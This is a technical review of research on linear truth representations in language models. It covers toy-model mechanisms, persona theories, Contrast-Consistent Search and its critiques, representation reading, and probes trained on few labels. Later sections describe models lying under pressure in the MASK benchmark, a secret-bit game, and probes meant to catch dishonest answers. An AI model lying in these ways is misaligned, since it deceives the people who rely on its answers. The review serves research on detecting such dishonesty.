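Here $e$ marks input entries, $u$ marks prediction entries, $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and the coefficients are positive. "France" raises the prediction of Paris and lowers the input entry for France. "Paris" does the reverse. After "France, Paris", the changes cancel, and they cancel exactly if $\alpha_1=\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2$. After "France, Rome", four changes remain, at the entries for France, Italy, Paris and Rome.

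Suppose each leftover has size 1, and the list also holds a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position in the text. The list then has length $\sqrt2$ after a true pair and $\sqrt6$ after a false one. Normalisation divides each entry by this length, so the position entry becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one, and a linear probe can read truth from that entry alone.

Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the attribute. The lists for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any direction therefore gives the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false ones, so no cut-off can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

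The same reasoning applies to any activations that are just the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute. If a dataset includes such swapped pairs, a linear probe cannot learn to compute truth from separate representations of the subject and the attribute. For the probe to work, the model must already have combined the two.

The toy model also uses the signal. After a true pair, normalisation strengthens the prediction of the stored answer for the next subject, so the model becomes more confident. After a false pair, the stored answers for the two subjects tie, so the model is less confident.

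This version learned to separate true from false even when every training text was true. The separation is a by-product of how the model stores facts. But once Ravfogel and colleagues also let the model learn which tokens to attend to, training on true texts alone no longer produced the separation. The model learned to ignore the first pair, which didn't help it predict the next one. Co-occurrence may therefore matter mostly because it makes earlier text useful for prediction, so the model keeps attending to it.

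### Facts first, truth later

For their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects and 99% true texts. Learning went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute almost all the probability, even in false texts, but linear probes could not yet tell true texts from false ones. The probes abruptly became able to do so at around 7,500 batches, or about a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute in false texts. Raising the share of true texts delayed the second phase, as the smaller reduction in loss would suggest, but the phase still occurred when 99.9% of texts were true.

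Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order when they trained small transformers of two to nine layers, this time with MLPs, on English sentences about real people and places. Each model was trained on only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment cannot show why one direction would represent truth in both geography and arithmetic.

### Inferring who is writing

An older explanation is based on authors instead of facts. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that no author is right about everything, so a model needs some way to connect authors who are right about different things. If reliable authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can group them into a truthful "persona". It can then infer from a text whether its author belongs to that group, and continue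 the text accordingly.

Their most direct test used arithmetic. They gave each operator two meanings, so that "op(3, 2)" might give 5 or 1, and arbitrarily called one meaning true. In one training set, two of the four authors mostly used the true meaning of every operator and the other two mostly used the false one. In the other set, each author was right about different operators. Probes trained on half the operators did better on the other half when the reliable authors formed a group. In a related experiment, the model also gave true answers for a truthful author on an operator it had never seen that author use, but only if such a group existed. Even for an unreliable author, a probe could read the true answer with 93% accuracy, against 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation, so the model seems to have worked out both the true and false answers before choosing one. But the two groups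 were equally consistent, and only the researchers' labels made one of them truthful.

The evidence from a larger model is more ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, a post-trained model, questions that invite common misconceptions. Using only the model's activations on the question, a probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). They take this as evidence that the model had inferred a persona. However, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes can predict, before a model answers, whether it will recall a fact, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for Gemma-2-2b. Their prompts were plain ones about films, songs, cities and footballers, with little to suggest an unreliable author. The probe on Alpaca may therefore have detected whether the model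 knew the answer, rather than a persona.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers, and its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on about 160 questions worked as well as training on four times as many, which fits the idea that training selected something already present in the model. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may come from habits specific to the benchmark, where "no" is often the right answer.

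### Where the two accounts part

Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. Under both, false statements early in a text should make later answers worse. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This result fits both accounts, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A model that simply continued a pattern of wrong answers would also behave this way.

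The two explanations differ on where the signal comes from. If a model compares each claim with facts it has stored, the signal should appear only once the claim is complete, should not need clues from style, and should be missing for facts the model never learned. If a model instead infers the author, the signal can appear before any claim, should depend on style, and should extend to claims the model knows nothing about.

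Results on plain statements favour the explanation that models compare claims with stored facts. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", an example from Marks and Tegmark, has the same style as the true sentences in their data, yet probes still separate true statements from false ones. A model could infer from this sentence that its author is unreliable, as the persona explanation holds, but only after checking the claim against what it has stored.

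Neither account gives reason to expect a fully abstract representation of truth, and large models do seem to lack one. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, rearranged their word order or translated them, and trained new probes on each altered version. On the original simple statements, probes on a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model could answer correctly. Unfamiliar wording could prevent a model from retrieving the stored fact or from recognizing what kind of author wrote the statement.

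*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain with either account. The study replayed role-play conversations to a Gemma model, including one about the spiritual power of chakras. The model's representation of what was factual reversed for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. A single judgement about the whole document, or about its author, should have changed the representation for both kinds of question.

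### Truth probes during training

Pretraining creates something that probes can read. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with a copy with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC on the random copy and 1.0 on the pretrained model.

Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Pythia-6.9B, an open pretrained model, to see when the signal develops. They gave the model texts in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of text.

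| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The model still learned facts first, but the gap was smaller than in the toy model. It reached half its final score on facts by about step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from chance to its final score by about step 10,000. In the toy model, the gap was more than sevenfold and the second phase was abrupt. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training.

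The toy model's mechanism does not carry over to Pythia either. The study found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that prediction can produce a truth direction without stylistic clues, but it is poor evidence about how a large model computes one.

Linear probes for truth also improve gradually over the pretraining of OLMo-3, a newer open model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on its checkpoints using pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". For the 7-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 0.714 after 10,000 steps to 0.849 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.889 in the released pretrained model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.823 after 15,000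 steps to 0.897 and 0.928 at the same two later points. Each probe was trained on a million labels, so these figures don't measure how early in training a handful of labels would be enough.

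## Finding truth without labels

Wu and Wei trained each probe on a million labels, while Burns and colleagues used none. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that researchers can search for directly. For example, if "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions of each question opposite scores. If CCS works, the model probably already represented the distinction between true and false, because CCS has no labels to learn it from. But the model also represents many other distinctions, which are hard to tell apart without the labels researchers normally use.

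### Contrast-Consistent Search step by step

CCS starts from a set of questions with two possible answers each. For each question $q_i$, the researcher writes a contrast pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and the other in "No" ($x_i^-$). The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and saves its activations at the last token of each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

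The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would separate every pair perfectly and answer no questions. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of each kind of text:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" texts. Both kinds now average zero, so the last word alone no longer separates them.

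A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$. Training looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. After training, the method answers a question by averaging its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

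$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\left[p(x_i^+) + (1-p(x_i^-))\right].$$

Four imaginary probes would score as follows on the pair about cats:

| Probability for "Yes" text | Probability for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Combined probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
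| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The probe in the last row implies that cats are not mammals, yet its loss is as low as that of the probe in the first row. A probe that exactly reverses true and false satisfies both conditions as well as a correct one. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true". They scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so 20% would count as 80%. This slightly raises the chance baseline, because random guesses on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. In practice, a few labels would be enough to choose the side. If a probe is right on 71% of questions with its sides correctly assigned, a majority vote over nine labelled questions picks the correct assignment about 91% of the time.

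Labels may not be necessary even to tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" to join two statements that the probe has put in different groups. One of the statements must be false, so the joined sentence is false too, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate the joined sentence. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised.

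### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, topic classification, story completion, common sense and questions about a passage. One model, T0, had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Averaged over the other five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for the labelled probe, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between them. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

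Results varied widely between models. CCS beat calibrated prompting by almost 13 points on T5 but lost to it by 2 points on RoBERTa. GPT-J is the most relevant case because it is the closest of the six to today's pretrained models. On GPT-J, CCS reached 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for prompting and 78.1% for the labelled probe, so its gain over prompting was only about a quarter of the probe's.

Results on newer models can be much better, at least on simple statements. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. Using the activations at the answer word, CCS averaged 99% or more on number comparisons, Spanish translations and which country a city is in, and 93% on Amazon reviews. But it averaged only 59% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows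 from another.

CCS might only recover the answer that the model was about to give. To test this, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, for example). On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that the model still represented the truth while its output went wrong. Most of the other models gave about the same answers with the absurd text as without it. Burns and colleagues also found similar effects when the added answers were correct, so the strange format may have caused the drop. The robustness of CCS also depended on where they read the activations. In UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. A cleaner test is to train a model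 to give systematically wrong answers.

A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS does more than read the model's output. Burns and colleagues took DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, and gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill. They put the candidate label, "positive" or "negative", before the review instead of after it. This left little to push the model's output at the last token towards either label, and a classifier based on that output reached 71.6% accuracy. CCS reached 93.7% from the activations at the same position. This shows that the activations contained more than the output, but the task was to judge whether a label fits a review, which is a narrow kind of truth.

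### Where labels came back in

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 or more unlabelled pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped. CCS sometimes did well with only one, though results varied greatly between datasets. They take this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it varies strongly in the activations and is easy to find.

The result from training on a single pair is less impressive than it sounds. For each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues ran this test with the prompt that had the best zero-shot accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels. The normalisation also needs more than one pair. With only one, each average equals the activation itself, so subtracting it leaves zero. Unless the researchers skipped this step, they must have computed the averages from additional unlabelled text.

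A less obvious use of labels affects all the main results. Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that the two answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why this matters. Suppose that truth adds 1 to a text's score along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1, and that the correct answer is "Yes" for 90% of questions. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. After the normalisation subtracts these averages, the scores are as follows:

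| Correct answer | "Yes" text before | "No" text before | "Yes" text after | "No" text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (90% of questions) | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| No (10% of questions) | −1 | 1 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

For nine questions in ten, the gap between the true and the false text has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and a little noise can reverse it. If every correct answer were "Yes", the gap would vanish. The normalisation cannot separate the effect of the word "Yes" from the effect of truth when the two coincide.

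In practice, CCS tolerated moderate imbalance. Its performance dropped considerably once one answer was correct for 80% of the questions about film reviews, or about 90% of those in RTE. This is a serious limitation for safety uses, because a question such as whether a plan would be catastrophic should nearly always have the same answer. Without labels, a researcher also can't check the balance directly.

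### Taking the largest difference

Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method with no loss to tune, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair and used the first principal component of these differences as the probe. They then split the questions into two groups by the sign of their scores. The idea is that the two texts in a pair are almost identical except for their truth, so truth should account for most of the variation in the differences.

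This averaged 70.1% over the same five models, only 1.1 points below CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2023 analysis by Scott Emmons, who concluded that most of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important. If he is right, CCS works mainly because the texts in each pair differ in little besides their truth, rather than because the loss uses the logic of truth.

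But PCA on pair differences contains a consistency condition of its own, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, point out. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both average zero after the normalisation, so the variance that PCA maximises is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

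The confidence part is large when scores are far from zero, and the consistency part is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs. The similar accuracy of PCA and CCS is therefore only weak evidence that consistency is irrelevant.

Schouten and Bloem found cases where the two methods perform differently. At the answer word, PCA did about as well as CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable. They then read the activations one token later, at the full stop. They also tested their own method, which keeps only the consistency part of the formula above and has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on a random starting point.

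| Dataset, read at the full stop | First principal component | CCS (median) | Consistency part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

In these three cases, a later principal component classified at least 92% of the examples correctly. So the differences did encode truth, but they varied more along another direction. Emmons's conclusion holds at the answer word, where the contrast has just appeared, but fails on some datasets one token later.

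The two CCS losses also work differently from how Burns and colleagues intended. On five datasets where CCS works, Schouten and Bloem removed the consistency loss, and average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. When they removed the confidence loss instead, it fell to between 60% and 70%. It remained low, between 58% and 74%, even when they ruled out the trivial solution that the confidence loss was meant to prevent. Their explanation is that any direction along which the activations barely vary is automatically consistent, since all its probabilities are close to 0.5. The confidence loss steers the search away from such directions and towards prominent ones. The exact form of the loss seems to matter less. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues derived a different loss that, at one setting, yields a probe with weights very similar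 to those of the CCS probe. There is tentative evidence that another setting yields a more accurate probe.

### Representation reading

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) relies even more heavily on prominence. Its technique, linear artificial tomography, drops the requirement that the two texts in a pair answer the same question. The researcher puts each example into a template that names the concept, such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", followed by the example and then "The amount of truthfulness is". The model's activations at the last token should then reflect the judgement of truthfulness it would write next.

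The researcher pairs the stimuli at random, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, rescales the differences and takes their first principal component. Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 pairs. In about half of random pairs, both stimuli are true or both are false, so those pairs contain little information about truth. The template, in which the researcher specifies the concept in words instead of labels, makes truth prominent in the remaining pairs. Zou and colleagues note that striking stimuli don't guarantee a clear signal without the template.

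Labels are still needed to choose the sign of the direction and the layer to read it from. In the smallest experiment, Llama-2-13B-Chat generated five question-and-answer examples of varying truthfulness as stimuli, and just five more for choosing the sign and layer. Zou and colleagues then tested the direction on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the model must pick the one true answer. They compared this method with picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and with prompting the model to rate how truthful each answer is.

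| Model | Most probable answer | Prompted rating | Representation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% |

Stimuli from two other sources gave similar results. Zou and colleagues infer that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness, and that their low scores under standard testing largely reflect dishonesty. The first inference has some support, since directions from unrelated data agree. The second goes too far, because the standard test measures which answer is the most likely text, and a model can assign high probability to a popular misconception without asserting it. Asking the largest model directly about truthfulness recovered nearly three quarters of the improvement. These models are also post-trained, and at the 7B size the pretrained version's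 accuracy often declined in later layers where the chat version's did not.

Zou and colleagues also compared the technique with few-shot prompting on five question-answering benchmarks, giving both methods the same number of examples. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, representation reading scored 1 to 11 points higher on all five. On the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 65.7%, compared with 59.9% for few-shot prompting. Both methods used labels, since few-shot prompting included them in its examples and representation reading needed them to choose the layer and the sign. In a small fraction of runs, accuracy fell far below the average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to random stimuli that happened to differ in some superficial way, which the first principal component captured instead.

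They also report that representation reading does much better than CCS, averaging 82% against 69% over six datasets with DeBERTa. However, the two setups differed in more than the search method. Representation reading used a separate template for each task and took the activations at the word naming the concept, such as "plausible", while the CCS figures come from the original CCS paper.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

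Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no property of the questions can. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe that outputs $h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h(q)$ for the "No" text. Its losses are

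$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

A probe that answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters can achieve a perfect loss. The conditions require the output to flip between the two texts of a pair, but they don't constrain which questions get a "Yes", which is what determines whether the answers are correct. For $n$ questions, all $2^n$ possible sets of answers achieve the same perfect loss.

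A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any set of answers one would like it to give. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, replace both of its probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. The loss stays the same, and the probe now gives all the desired answers. (Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct the confidence loss, which in its original form rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.)

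Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. A linear probe cannot combine "has an even number of letters" with "ends in Yes" if the model represents the two separately, for the same reason that it cannot compute whether a city and a country match. With fewer training pairs than dimensions, it could still fit almost any answers to the training questions, but the fit would not carry over to new questions. CCS could therefore plausibly find such a combination instead of truth only if the model already represents it. The proof removes the theoretical reason to expect CCS to find truth, but experiments are needed to show which feature it finds in practice.

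### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews, each followed by a statement that it was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method all classified the reviews well without the added words, but fell to chance with them. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, and some did so with 100% accuracy.

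In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could be detecting just whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so the result does not necessarily mean that the model represents what Alice believes.

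In the subtlest test, worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice classifies texts correctly but, as an anti-capitalist, refuses to identify anything as a company. The prompt never gave her opinion of the text to be classified. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, while staying accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

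Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models still represented the correct answer, and labels were enough to distinguish it from more prominent features. This fits the idea that labels identify something the model already represents, and suggests that labels are most useful when truth is not the most prominent difference between the texts.

It is unclear how far the experiments generalise. The distractions are artificial, and a researcher who saw "Banana" at the end of half the prompts would remove it. The distractions also had less effect on some models. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similar effect. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect on other models, and they could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result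 on any of the three models they tried.

The same failure can occur on data that nobody has tampered with. In COPA, a prompt describes an event, such as a host serving dinner, and offers two possible causes or effects. On the direction that Schouten and Bloem's method ranked first, the most extreme scores separated pleasant alternatives ("His guests were gracious") from unpleasant ones ("His guests went hungry"). The direction ranked second predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy. The rankings also contained a warning sign that can be seen without labels. One direction stood out clearly from the rest on Amazon reviews, but two did on COPA, and no single direction dominated on other datasets where CCS was unreliable.

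Farquhar and colleagues discuss a possible reply from Burns. If a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and then work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since they expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and people. Researchers could still use a long list if they had a few labels on questions where the features disagree.

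### Normalising within clusters

Subtracting one text of a pair from the other doesn't cancel Alice's opinion or the word "Banana", even though each appears in both texts. Laurito and colleagues explain that the model may have a feature that depends on the combination of words, with a value of +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. This feature flips within every pair, as truth does. It also averages zero over all the "positive" texts, because half end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the usual normalisation doesn't remove it.

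They fix this by normalising similar pairs separately. To find similar pairs, they average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever flips between the texts and keeps whatever they share, such as the added word. They then cluster the pairs by these averages. If the clustering separates "Banana" from "Shed", every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has +1 on the combined feature, so their average is also +1 and subtracting it leaves zero. Subtracting the average does not remove truth, because about half the "positive" texts in each cluster are true.

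Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model, with these accuracies:

| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Common claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

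Clustering recovered more than half of the performance lost to the random words, but both methods still did much worse than the labelled probe. Clustering also brings back the problem of balance within individual clusters. The algorithm accepts clusters of five pairs, and if the two answers are equally likely, five questions will all have the same correct answer one time in sixteen. When that happens, normalisation removes the information about truth along with the distraction.

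The method can only remove features that depend on something the two texts share. It can't remove a feature that tracks what most people believe, because that belief flips between "Yes" and "No" just as truth does, so it doesn't show up in the pair's average. Laurito and colleagues therefore say they have not solved the problem of separating a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's knowledge.

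The last two rows of the table concern sensitivity to the prompt. The unsupervised methods were more accurate when the prompt introduced answers from a careful Professor Smith, who avoids common myths, and clustering made no difference. Farquhar and colleagues, who had also raised this problem, argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. The labelled probe scored 0.81 with either prompt, so the information was also available with the plain one. The professor prompt seems to have made truth more prominent, and without labels a researcher has no principled way to know which prompt does that.

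Researchers still work with these methods. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal adapted CCS to matched pairs of harmful and safe statements, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes it in a new set of stress tests.

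## How accuracy grows with the number of labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on several hundred labels per dataset, and it was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, which used no labels. That comparison doesn't show whether the probe needed all those labels or only ten of them. Later studies vary the number of labels, but the counts they emphasize tend to leave out many of the labels they used.

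### A few lies and many honest answers

A developer who wants to catch a model lying may have thousands of honest outputs and only a handful of confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under these conditions on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They used MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes with neutral questions and then pressures it to answer differently. In one prompt, the user's boss has given the wrong year for when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the user tells the assistant to agree. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally, then trained 13 kinds of probe on between 1 and 150 dishonest answers.

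Each probe also received either as many honest answers as dishonest ones or 340 honest answers. For the five best probes, the larger honest set raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 with 1 to 10 dishonest answers, but by only 0.007 with 50 to 150. A stricter measure is the share of lies a probe catches while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest answers. The larger honest set raised that share by 3.4 percentage points with 1 to 10 dishonest answers and by 4.1 with 50 to 150.

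The difference-in-means probe gives a rough idea of why honest examples help and why they can't help much. If activations in both classes vary by the same amount $\sigma^2$ around their averages, the noise in the direction is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{lies}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{honest}}}\right)$$

in each dimension. Five lies and five honest answers give $0.40\,\sigma^2$. Raising the honest answers to 340 gives $0.203\,\sigma^2$, about the same as ten of each. Even an unlimited supply of honest answers is therefore worth no more than doubling both classes, because the noise from the five lies remains.

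The 340 honest answers are labeled too, so the "handful" counts only the labeled lies. Leaving out the honest answers is reasonable if lies are rare, because unchecked outputs could replace them. If a model lies 1% of the time, 340 unchecked outputs would include three or four lies, too few to change the average much.

The same comparison on spam emails, with Gemma-2-9B, gave a gain of 0.045 with 1 to 10 spam examples and no gain with 50 to 150. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested those probes on spam text messages, the gain was only 0.012 with 1 to 10 examples, and the probes did slightly worse with 50 to 150. They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam in imitation of the real examples. Doubling the spam this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

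The spam data contain only emails that the model classifies correctly when prompted, so prompting is always right by construction and no probe can beat it. This makes the task a good test of how many labels a probe needs to find a distinction the model is known to make, but the task cannot reveal knowledge missing from the model's output.

On MASK, the model does output something other than what it believes, but other things may correlate with the dishonesty that the probe is meant to detect. Jayabahu ran a relevant control in the secret-bit game by inserting responses that give no value for the bit. None of these responses is a lie, yet honesty probes still separated trials where the instructions called for a lie from trials where they didn't. A probe trained on MASK might similarly detect how strongly the prompt pressures the model.

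### Fifty questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied truth as correct answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the correct one. They averaged these fifty differences to get a direction, and the method picks the answer with the highest projection onto it. They tested five post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

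On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 41.0% when choosing the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability, and 61.1% when using the direction. On TruthfulQA, the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. Logistic regression on the same examples did about equally well.

Fifty questions with four answers each make 200 labelled answers. Armstrong and colleagues also used a fifth of the held-out questions to choose the layer, which adds 100 questions if they held out 500.

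Accuracy did not improve when the number of labeled questions rose from 50 to 100. Qwen-2.5-1.5B stayed at 60.6% at the layer used for this comparison, and Gemma-2-2B went from 67.8% to 65.6%, a drop small enough to be chance on 500 test questions. The paper compared only these two sizes, so its results don't show how accuracy rises over the first 50 questions, where the method does its learning.

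They explain the plateau by the consistency of the differences across questions. Their measure divides the length of the average difference by its typical spread in one dimension, and for Qwen-2.5-1.5B it is 8.4. This sounds like a signal far above the noise. However, fifty random differences with nothing in common would also have an average of some length, because small errors add up over 1,536 dimensions. If the spread is similar in every dimension, the measure would come out at about

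$$\sqrt{d/N}=\sqrt{1536/50}\approx 5.5,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of questions. The direction is still better than noise, as its accuracy confirms, but 8.4 is much less impressive next to 5.5 than next to zero.

A highly consistent direction can also encode the wrong concept. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation on a blank answer instead of those on the wrong answers, the consistency measure rose to 49.4, but accuracy fell to 35.1%, below that of the model's own probabilities. They conclude that this direction encodes the presence of an answer. Fifty labelled examples were plenty to find it, but it was nearly useless for telling which answer was correct.

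The comparison with the model's own probabilities was unfair. That baseline measures how likely each answer's text is after the question, averaged over its tokens, without the other options in the prompt. A correct answer in unusual wording can therefore score lower than a wrong one in familiar wording. The direction also used labelled examples from the same benchmark, which the baseline did not. A fairer test lists all the options by letter in the prompt and compares the letters' probabilities.

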